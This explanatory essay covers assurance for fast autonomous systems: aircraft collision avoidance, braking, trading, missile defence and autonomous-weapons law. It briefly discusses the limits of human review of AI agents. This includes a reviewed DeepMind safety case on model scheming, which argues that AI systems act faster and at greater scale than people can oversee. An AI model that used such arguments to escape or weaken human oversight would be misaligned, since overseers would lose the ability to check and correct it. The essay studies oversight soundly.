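# Assurance Requirements for Autonomous Systems That Act Faster Than Human Decision-Making

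## Systems that must act before a person can

Some machines have to act before any person could notice a danger, judge it and respond. Emergency brakes, aircraft collision avoidance, missile defence, electronic trading and AI software agents all work this way at least part of the time. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system will behave as required. With most machines, some of that confidence comes from an operator who can step in when things go wrong. Where nobody can step in soon enough, the confidence has to come from what engineers specify, check and build in beforehand, and from safeguards that act as fast as the machine does.

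On 5 May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter blacked out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was watching from a second F-16 and, according to *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016), first radioed the student to recover at 12,320 feet, then again two seconds later at 10,800 feet. A little under two seconds after that, the instructor was making a third call when the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. It rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

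Auto GCAS continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path meets the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls at about 5 g until it is clear, according to Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the Air Force's own account. The system cannot move the throttle, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016), and this F-16 was diving in full afterburner. The student woke to the word "recover" and was confused for about a second. In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, the student recalls thinking at first that they were waking up in bed. The automatic recovery had already started when the student began to pull.

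Speed was only part of the problem. A conscious pilot would probably have pulled out of the dive, but the student was unconscious and could not respond to the cockpit's spoken warnings. The instructor, an expert who was alert and watching, recognised the danger while there was still room to recover. But an instructor in another aircraft could only talk, and the student's F-16 lost some 3,500 feet during the four seconds of talking.

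### The time budget

Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, offer a simple way to reason about such cases. They add up the time it takes to recognise a situation, to act on it, and for the machine to respond, and they compare the total with the time available between the first trigger and the harm. They count deciding as part of recognising. With deciding on its own, the condition for a successful intervention is:

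detection + decision + action + machine response < time available

The time budget runs from the first sign of a hazard to the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. It excludes the time the machine itself takes to respond, and detection, decision and action must all fit within it.

The time available to respond and the time an operator needs both vary from one occasion to the next, so comparing their averages can mislead. Sherry and Bashatah recommend that designers establish the shortest, longest and most common time available for each hazard, and then show that the operator finishes too late in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

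Braking makes a convenient worked example, though here it is easier to count in metres, because a car that slows down also takes longer to arrive. A vehicle at speed *v* that waits *t* seconds and then brakes at deceleration *a* stops in

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop once braking begins. A machine delay of 0.2 seconds increases the total to 29 m, while a human delay of 1.5 seconds increases it to 55 m. If an obstacle appears between 29 and 55 m ahead, only the machine can brake in time to prevent the crash.

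| Obstacle appears at | Machine, 0.2 s delay | Person, 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | stops with 31 m to spare | stops with 5 m to spare |
| 40 m | stops with 11 m to spare | hits at 15.5 m/s |
| 27 m | hits at 5.7 m/s | hits at 20 m/s, before braking starts |

At 40 m the time budget is the 15 m of spare road divided by 20 m/s, or three quarters of a second. As the last row shows, a machine that acts too late to prevent a collision may still remove most of the speed before impact. The range of distances at which only the machine can prevent a collision widens in proportion to speed, from 26 m at 20 m/s to 39 m at 30 m/s.

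The human delay is reasonable for a driver who is surprised. *Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) reports average brake reaction times of 1.62 and 1.42 seconds, but also one of 0.73 seconds, and drivers who know what is coming need about half as long as drivers who do not. The machine delay is somewhat short. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) models a United Nations rule for automated lane-keeping as braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds, which at 20 m/s means stopping in about 40 m. A person braking equally hard after 1.5 seconds would need 63 m. These figures change the stopping distances, but there is still a range of more than 20 m in which only the machine can stop in time.

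Sherry and Bashatah examined ten rear-end crashes with usable data. In three, the driver needed to brake harder. In the other seven, avoiding the collision would have taken a deceleration above 0.7 g (about 7 m/s²), and they class intervention as impossible. These seven crashes show that such situations occur, but not how often, because the sample is small and excludes drivers who braked in time.

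Missile defence allows more time, but the decision is much harder. *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026) considers the American plan to destroy intercontinental missiles from orbit during the boost phase, while their rocket motors are still burning. A solid-fuel missile typically boosts for about 170 seconds, and one from the nearest Russian base could strike Seattle after boosting for only 150. Even an automatic system could probably not fire in the first 45 seconds, and it would usually need another 30 or more to confirm that the rocket is a missile on an attack course. On the Seattle trajectory, that leaves about 75 seconds for the interceptor to arrive.

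Allowing more time to decide therefore requires substantially more interceptors, but cutting that time raises the risk of firing at something that was never an attack. Lamb estimates that, with 30 seconds for assessment, defending the continental United States would take 4,000 orbiting interceptors against a single missile and 40,000 against a salvo of ten.

### Too short, or too many

In the braking car and the missile defence system, a single event is over too quickly, and extra staff would not help. Elsewhere a person could judge any one decision perfectly well, but the decisions arrive in numbers that no staff can get through. If a system makes *n* decisions an hour and each takes a reviewer *h* hours, complete review needs *n* × *h* reviewers. An agent issuing 600 commands an hour, at 30 seconds of attention each, would keep five people fully occupied. (These figures are only for illustration.)

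The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) cites 154 trillion events in the audit trail of American trading in 2024, up from 109 trillion in 2022. The 2024 total averages roughly 600 billion events per trading day.

Trading also produces single events that end before a person can react. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted the times a share price moved more than 0.8% in one direction, over more than ten trades, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 across 100 heavily traded US stocks. Much of the rise came from 28 January 2021, in the middle of a short squeeze, which had 492 events, 444 of them in American Airlines stock. Without that day, the 2021 count is still 969.

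Researchers disagree about whether fast machines cause these events. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) found crashes lasting under 650 milliseconds and attributed them to a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. Henrichs and colleagues put more weight on brief shortages of buy and sell offers, which traders of any kind can cause by cancelling orders. Under either explanation, a person has almost no chance to intervene while the price is moving.

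The main problem with software agents is volume. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic reviews its coding tool now that its model, Claude, writes roughly 90% of the code. The team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, and one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects to a Google DeepMind safety argument that relied partly on human oversight, by analogy with the oversight of employees. The reviewers reply that AI systems act faster and at greater scale than employees, and may produce more output than people can realistically review. The systems' errors are also more likely to coincide than employees' errors, because a flaw in a model can appear in every copy at once.

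An operator who faces too many decisions can slow the system down, review a sample of its decisions, or require approval only for dangerous actions. These remedies don't help with a car 40 m from an obstacle, because the car must act before a person can.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers use three phrases to describe a person's part in a system's decisions. A person *in the loop* must command or approve an action before it happens. A person *on the loop* watches the system and can intervene, but the system acts without prior approval. A person *out of the loop* has no part in the individual decision, though people still choose where the system runs and within what limits.

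Sherry and Bashatah describe how operators have moved, over a long period, from commanding automation to supervising it. Nearly all the practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treat a person in the loop as today's default for AI, and many expect a similar shift, with people moving onto the loop as confidence grows. One who works on defence surveillance is an exception, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do.

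Some designers want to leave the level of automation open until the moment of use. General Michael Guetlein, who heads the Golden Dome programme, said in August 2026 that operators would be able to set it anywhere "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. He expects them to move towards full automation as a fight becomes too fast for humans. On Lamb's figures, the lower settings would leave an interceptor very little time to reach a boosting missile.

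Labels such as "on the loop" describe a person's assigned role, but the time available determines whether they can perform it. A driver who supervises an automated car is on the loop. If an obstacle appears 40 m ahead at 20 m/s, the driver has three quarters of a second to start braking in time to stop, and needs about twice that long to react. The driver is therefore out of the loop for that event, regardless of the role described in the manual.

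People can still decide in advance what a system may do when it must act before they can. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) develops this approach for computer security, where a machine may be leaking data and a defensive system may have to disconnect it before anyone can give permission. An accountable person sets an "action envelope", a class of actions that the system may take at speed, within stated bounds, provided the organisation can reverse them soon enough. People audit those actions afterwards. Any other action either requires approval or is unavailable to the system.

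### What assurance has to establish

An essay in Aerospace America distinguishes automation, which executes a defined task, from autonomy, which is delegated authority to choose and act towards a goal within set bounds. Neither requires AI. As people delegate more authority and have less time to take it back, they rely more on the confidence they had in the system beforehand.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that making a system more reliable counts as assurance only when someone can justify a claim that failures will stay below some bound, such as one in a million demands. Engineers start by identifying hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, and derive requirements from them.

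Verification checks that the system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that the requirements are the right ones. Hobbs and colleagues phrase these as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?" For Auto GCAS, verification can establish that the autopilot pulls up whenever the predicted path touches the terrain. But some pilots complained early on that it pulled them out of strafing runs, in which they dive at the ground on purpose. Only validation would catch this problem, because the software can cause it while meeting its requirement exactly.

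Requirements also hold only under stated conditions, such as location, weather and traffic. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. The braking example assumed a road surface that allows braking at 8 m/s². If a wet surface allows only 4 m/s², the machine needs 54 m to stop instead of 29 m, so it too would hit an obstacle 40 m away.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a four-state model to show what can go wrong and where engineers can intervene. A system may be working, in error, in safe failure or in unsafe failure. A *fault* is the underlying cause, such as a design mistake or a broken part. It produces an *error*, which is a wrong value or configuration inside the system. If the error affects the system's outward behaviour, the result is a *failure*. In a ground-avoidance system, a mountain missing from the terrain map would be a fault, the false prediction of a clear path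 would be an error, and the missing pull-up would be a failure.

The model yields three strategies:

- **Fault avoidance** keeps the system from leaving the working state at all, through rigorous design and checking.
- **Fault tolerance** accepts that errors will occur and returns the system to the working state before they become failures.
- **Failure management and resilience** steer towards safe failures and then recover. A failed train that halts and goes out of service has failed safely. After a crash, recovery may mean redesigning the signals, at far greater cost.

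Resilience, more fully, is the ability to limit the damage of a failure, keep essential functions going and recover.

Speed affects fault tolerance most. In slower systems, a person often notices an odd reading and corrects the error, returning the system to normal operation. When a system must act faster than a person can react, another component has to do this. Auto GCAS did it for a human pilot, using an arrangement called runtime assurance, in which a checked component monitors an unchecked controller and overrides it when safety requires. Recovery after a failure can still proceed at human pace if the damage allows it.

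Bloomfield and Rushby think assurance for components that use machine learning has to rely mainly on fault tolerance rather than fault avoidance. Developers shape the behaviour of these components by experimenting with training examples, and nobody understands the inner workings well enough to justify strong claims about them. Fault tolerance, in turn, needs requirements clear enough for a monitor to recognise an error.

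The model fits less well when no component is at fault. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many of the worst failures, including the 2008 banking collapse, came from unexpected interactions between parts that were working as required. A sudden price crash could happen the same way, with every trading program doing what its designers intended. Resilience also does not suit every system. Where a failure would be irreversible or have very serious consequences for society, they would use resilience techniques to give early warning and detect near misses, so that people can impose controls before the system reaches a critical stage.

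## What a supervising person can still do

A common way to reduce the risks of a fast machine is to put a person in charge who can step in when it goes wrong. How well this protects people depends on how often the person would be in time and whether they would then do the right thing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission splits human error in power plants the same way. According to *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (Jefferson, Coles and colleagues, 2024), the commission's model adds the probability that a crew runs out of time to the probability that it makes a cognitive error.

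### How often the person is too late

Bashatah, Sherry and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) Using Model-Based Systems Engineering Diagrams*, turn the comparison of time needed with time available into a probability. They work with the margin between the two:

buffer = time available − time the procedure takes

The chance of failure is the probability that the buffer falls below zero.

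Suppose an operator has 8 seconds on average and needs 5. The averages suggest a comfortable 3 seconds to spare. But if the time available has a standard deviation of 2 seconds and the time needed one of 1.5, the buffer has a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds. With independent, bell-shaped distributions, the operator then finishes too late about 11.5% of the time. If both standard deviations were only half a second, the figure would be about one in 90,000, with exactly the same averages. In the first case, meeting the target of 0.1% that Sherry and Bashatah propose would take an average buffer of 7.7 seconds. (These figures are only for illustration.)

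To estimate how long real procedures take, Bashatah and colleagues give each step a range of times based on how often the operator performs it and how clear its cue is. A step with a prominent cue whose label matches the required action gets a range of 0.03 to 1.5 seconds. If the label is a poor match and the action comes up once a year or less, the range is 0.06 to 350 seconds, with a peak at 121. They then simulate the whole procedure many times. In one example, 23% of the runs finished too late, so the designers would need to change the procedure or the display.

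This is bad news for supervisors of reliable machines, because the more reliable the machine, the less often anyone practises stepping in.

Aircraft certification has assumed that pilots respond to faults much faster than they have in studies. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has test pilots wait a second to recognise a fault and up to three more before they react, and manufacturers have used the resulting four seconds as a design assumption for airline pilots. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) examined this practice after two crashes of that aircraft had killed 346 people. An international review of the aircraft's certification found no studies to support the guidance. In FAA studies, private and other general aviation pilots sometimes took minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction.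 Airline pilots in a NASA study also took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

A test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three-second figure to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

### Taking back the wheel

Cars with conditional automation let the driver read or watch a video, but the driver must take control when the car issues a takeover request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on this handover. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one earlier analysis of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a warning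 designed around the average would give many people too little time.

Experimenters commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds of warning, and studies recommend warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. Where Liang and colleagues could compare recommended warnings with takeover times, the warning was 6 seconds longer than the average takeover, which took only 2.65 seconds. Drivers seem to need most of the warning for what they do after they touch the controls. But if a warning comes very early, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

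*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) shows how a driver can take over in time and still crash. The experiment recruited 118 people aged 20 to 60 and analysed data from 113. Each participant read a text for about six minutes while a simulated car drove itself at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary one. Eight seconds before impact, the car signalled the driver to take over. Two faster vehicles were approaching in the left lane, and three seconds after the signal the first was in the driver's blind spot.

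Fifty of the 113 drivers collided with something, usually that first fast vehicle, although they had room to stop. A car at 110 km/h travels about 244 m in eight seconds, and a driver who took 2.72 seconds to respond and then braked at 8 m/s² would have needed about 140 m to stop. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and changed lanes behind both vehicles, and the other 22 merged between them. These 63 remembered the surrounding traffic somewhat better than the drivers who collided.

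The 44% collision rate is a poor guide to ordinary roads, because the researchers chose a scenario in which about half of an earlier group had crashed. The rate may also be slightly too low, because they excluded five people, some of whom lost control or never responded.

In the same experiment, drivers who were better at suppressing distractions were more likely to crash, possibly because they concentrated harder on the reading and relied too heavily on the car to handle the road. The effect is weak, and the simple comparison behind it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Schnebelen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a harder secondary task did not delay drivers in returning their hands to the wheel but made the takeover worse, which measuring reaction time alone would have missed.

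Some cars give far less warning than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real vehicles, including in situations where the automation let the car drift out of its lane. The takeover requests came 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before the cars left the lane. Hardly any driver who waited for the request could have responded in time.

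### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the official British summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's operators were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query for a friendly identification code, got no reply, and fired. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement.

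The operators had little reason to doubt the display. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could not see the wider air picture. They had also not loaded the codes for an unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted identification had failed, probably because of a power loss, and its crew did not know.

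The British board of inquiry concluded that if the operators had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Register (2004) reported that a Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White. That time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootings. It described the Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, at least eight of them successfully, during a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken the aircraft for a missile in even one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real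 ones. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

More control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado. The operators already had the authority to hold fire, and they had a minute to use it, which is long compared with most cases in this field. But nearly everything they knew about the target came through the system they were supposed to be checking. The board's other recommendations, on better identification equipment and shared information between air-defence systems, address that problem more directly.

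### The Überlingen collision of 2002

In the Patriot case people deferred to a machine that was wrong. The opposite had happened the summer before, when a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

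Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It first alerts pilots to nearby traffic and then, if the danger persists, issues an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew climbs while the other descends. Pilots carry out the manoeuvre themselves.

The aircraft were at the same height, 36,000 feet, on crossing paths. The investigators' timings and the intervals in *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* give this sequence:

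| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic alert |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 38 | The Tupolev begins to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

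One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that TCAS said "climb", and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew kept descending and did not tell the controller about the TCAS instruction. Their TCAS training had included no simulator practice because the simulator did not have the system.

The controller's instruction for the Tupolev to descend would have separated the two aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. It became fatal because the Boeing's crew were obeying TCAS, which had instructed them to make a descent that relied on the Tupolev climbing. When one crew overrides a coordinated system, the other crew's correct response can contribute to the danger.

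The investigators' list of causes, which Aviation Safety Network reproduces, also includes the incomplete and partly contradictory rules that crews had for using TCAS. Another listed cause is the air navigation company's long tolerance of one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested.

The BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure was for the crew to follow the TCAS instruction without delay and then report the manoeuvre. Checking with the controller first could use up the remaining time. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, took the same view, with an exception for dangers such as hitting the ground.

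### Why test pilots accepted Auto GCAS

TCAS relies on pilots to follow its instructions, but Auto GCAS, the ground-collision avoidance system that saved the F-16 student, takes the controls itself. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those willing to leave it on.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots who knew the system well. The pilots cared most that it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests and that it recovers the aircraft much as a pilot would. They could see a recovery coming because two arrows on the display converge as it approaches.

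In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe flight tests that engineers used to measure what counts as a false alarm to a pilot. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. The engineers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

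Earlier research had shown that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery. A useful warning would therefore have to come at least 2 seconds before the last moment to recover. Because pilots would still regard a warning that early as a nuisance, the engineers automated the recovery. A series of new warning systems had also failed to reduce the rate at which fighters flew into the ground, and pilots tended to switch off the ones that bothered them.

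Sixty-five percent of the test pilots said the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with was one at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. These pilots had watched the system work repeatedly before it entered service. Ordinary squadron pilots might have been warier, or too trusting. Lyons and colleagues worry that some might use the converging arrows to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

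### Work that suits human speed

People could have prevented all three shootdown and collision accidents, but mostly by acting well before the last minute. Planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the Patriot batteries, or narrowed the software's criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have. Regulators could have decided whether TCAS or the controller took precedence.

Operators can also choose a mode to suit the situation. Running Patriot in a largely automatic mode makes sense under a heavy missile attack, but much less sense when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. A commander can usually tell which situation applies, even if no operator can reliably judge a single track within a minute.

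Disconnecting a machine that is doing the wrong thing is harder, but people can do it when the harm builds slowly and the cue is clear. Aircraft certification relies on pilots to disconnect a runaway automatic trim system, so the assumption about how quickly they respond matters a great deal.

Review afterwards has no such time limit. The Tornado inquiry found that some power failures could stop the aircraft's identification signal without triggering a cockpit warning. The RAF commander who reviewed the findings recommended a warning for every type of failure and an identification check with a controller after each take-off. Review of AI software agents is less settled. RC Trust's *What happens to human oversight when AI Acts more and more Independently?* announced a doctoral project in November 2026 on how fatigue, time pressure and excessive trust affect the people who oversee these agents.

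### Whether to allow an override

The case for an override is that fast safeguards are sometimes wrong and their designers cannot foresee every use. An F-16 pilot on a strafing run, for example, has good reason to fly at the ground. People may also refuse a system they cannot stop, and the law now requires human oversight for some high-risk uses of AI.

But a person can also cancel a correct intervention, as the Tupolev's crew did when they had conflicting advice and half a minute to choose. A design that gave up control at the first touch of the stick would also be risky for someone like the F-16 student, who woke up confused during an automatic recovery.

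A rough calculation helps to separate the cases. Let *p* be the share of interventions that are wrong, *c* the chance that a person cancels a wrong one in time, and *w* the chance that they cancel a right one. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, an override helps when

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *w*

Suppose people catch half of the wrong interventions. If 1% of interventions are wrong, the override does more harm than good once people cancel more than about one in 200 of the right ones. The Patriots' targets in Iraq included nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 18% of those engagements were wrong. At that rate, the override does more good than harm as long as people cancel fewer than one in nine of the right ones. The Defense Science Board's call for more human control and the BFU's call for immediate obedience are therefore compatible. In practice, the harms are rarely equal,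 and *c* and *w* are hard to measure and get worse as time runs short.

A pilot who switches a safeguard off beforehand, rather than cancelling it halfway through, can decide calmly and with the mission in mind, but then has no protection if the danger turns out to be real. This helps explain why the Auto GCAS engineers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. They designed the system to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash in the historical record. A system that prevented all of them, but annoyed pilots into switching it off for a tenth of their dangerous flying, would prevent only 90%.

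## What laws and military rules require

Armed forces, lawmakers and transport authorities have written rules on how much control a person keeps over a fast machine, so designers cannot always decide this. People can exercise control before the machine acts, by setting its limits and approving its design. They can also intervene while it acts, or investigate and correct afterwards. If nobody can intervene in time, a duty to allow intervention does not prevent the first harmful act.

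### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The American military's main rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The department does not appear to have revised it since, although *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for updating the directive's definitions.

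Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen the individual target or a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Choosing a general class of targets is not enough, so a battery that fires at any incoming missile is autonomous even if a person is watching.

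The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that the 2023 text, like the original, does not clarify what "appropriate levels" means. The phrase covers the use of force in general, so it does not require anyone to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to activate the weapon, and against what targets.

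The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the period and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from an operator before continuing. When only seconds are available, breaking off may be the only option, which for a missile defence system means letting the missile through.

Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour found in service. Later software changes need fresh tests to show that critical safety features still work.

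The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so any numbers have to come from outside the directive. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, so a weapon could not meet the requirement by never firing.

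Three senior U.S. defense officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The senior officials check that adequate test plans exist at the first review and check the test results at the second. Lawyers also review the weapon at both stages. All these reviewers work for the department seeking the weapon, and its deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

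### Defences against sudden or massed attacks

Some of the fastest weapons are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised defences that select and engage materiel (equipment rather than people) to stop "time-critical or saturation attacks". They must be protecting an installation, vehicle, ship or aircraft with people in it. A related exemption covers supervised defences of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and does not require the attack to be time-critical.

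These weapons still need testing, legal review and a design that allows appropriate human judgment. Officials must also document why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

The Patriot batteries of 2003, running in automatic mode, would probably have qualified for the exemption. It is harder to apply to the orbiting interceptors in the Golden Dome plan. The directive allows a networked defence to be located away from the installation it protects, but destroying missiles over another continent is hard to describe as "local defense". Fully automatic interceptors would probably need the senior review or a waiver.

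Exempting supervised weapons because the attack is fast is in tension with their definition, which requires that the operator be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. Suppose, for illustration, that a battery engages a new target every four seconds and its operator needs ten seconds to recognise a mistake and stop it. The battery will have engaged three targets by then. The operator can still protect the fourth, but protecting the first three depends on the software's criteria and on where the commander allowed the battery to operate. If a single wrong shot is unacceptable, as it was for the Tornado's crew, it is doubtful that such a weapon meets the definition of "supervised".

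The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, no matter how autonomous they are. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, explains in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. A software agent that attacks a network at machine speed is therefore not covered by the best-known American rule on autonomous weapons.

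### The United Nations talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to them as it does to other weapons. Governments have discussed additional rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a report containing "a set of elements of an instrument", according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group will instead draft an instrument during 2027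 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument.

The elements are still the best guide to what a future agreement might require. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It proposed limiting the types of target, the length and area of the operation, and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person's involvement, including by learning as it operates.

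The draft also called for states to ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a state could meet this provision with a weapon that acts too fast for a person to stop, as long as the weapon can shut itself down.

The September report kept much of this approach. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written shortly before the draft was adopted, describes the draft's ban on using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The draft also called for tests in realistic and variable conditions, and for target selection that is "adequately predictable and reliable". It set no failure rate, and each state would review its own weapons.

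### Whether control can come before the attack

Governments disagree about whether limits set in advance are enough. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* (Varella, 2025) summarises a consultation at which Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that the law does not always require direct control while a weapon selects and engages a target. Germany expected people to exercise most control beforehand. Austria wanted control during both development and engagement. The United States opposed treating human control as a separate legal standard, and preferred to spell out existing law and the specific measures that help to meet it.

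Human Rights Watch objected that a kill switch is meaningful only if the operator has enough time to use it. It also argued that limits set long before an attack cannot replace judgment at the time of the attack. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and both can change after the commander sets the limits.

This objection is more serious when more can change between the decision and the shot. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defences for ten minutes on an empty sea can foresee fairly well what they might hit, but a commander who releases a weapon over a city for six hours cannot. Ireland similarly suggested that systems on the open sea might need less direct control than those in populated areas.

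The Red Cross wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. These stricter rules would still allow automatic missile defence. They would not have protected the Tornado, though, because a friendly warplane is also a military object.

According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Turkey's representative said just before the report's adoption that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase. Turkey also reads the text as allowing autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised in advance.

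The report's definition also makes assurance harder, because it covers any combination of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without its operator intervening. EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network of sensors and launchers, the combination used for a particular shot may change with circumstances, so it may be impossible to say in advance which components make up the weapon. Testers would then have to cover many possible combinations, some of which may first occur in combat.

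### The European Union's AI Act

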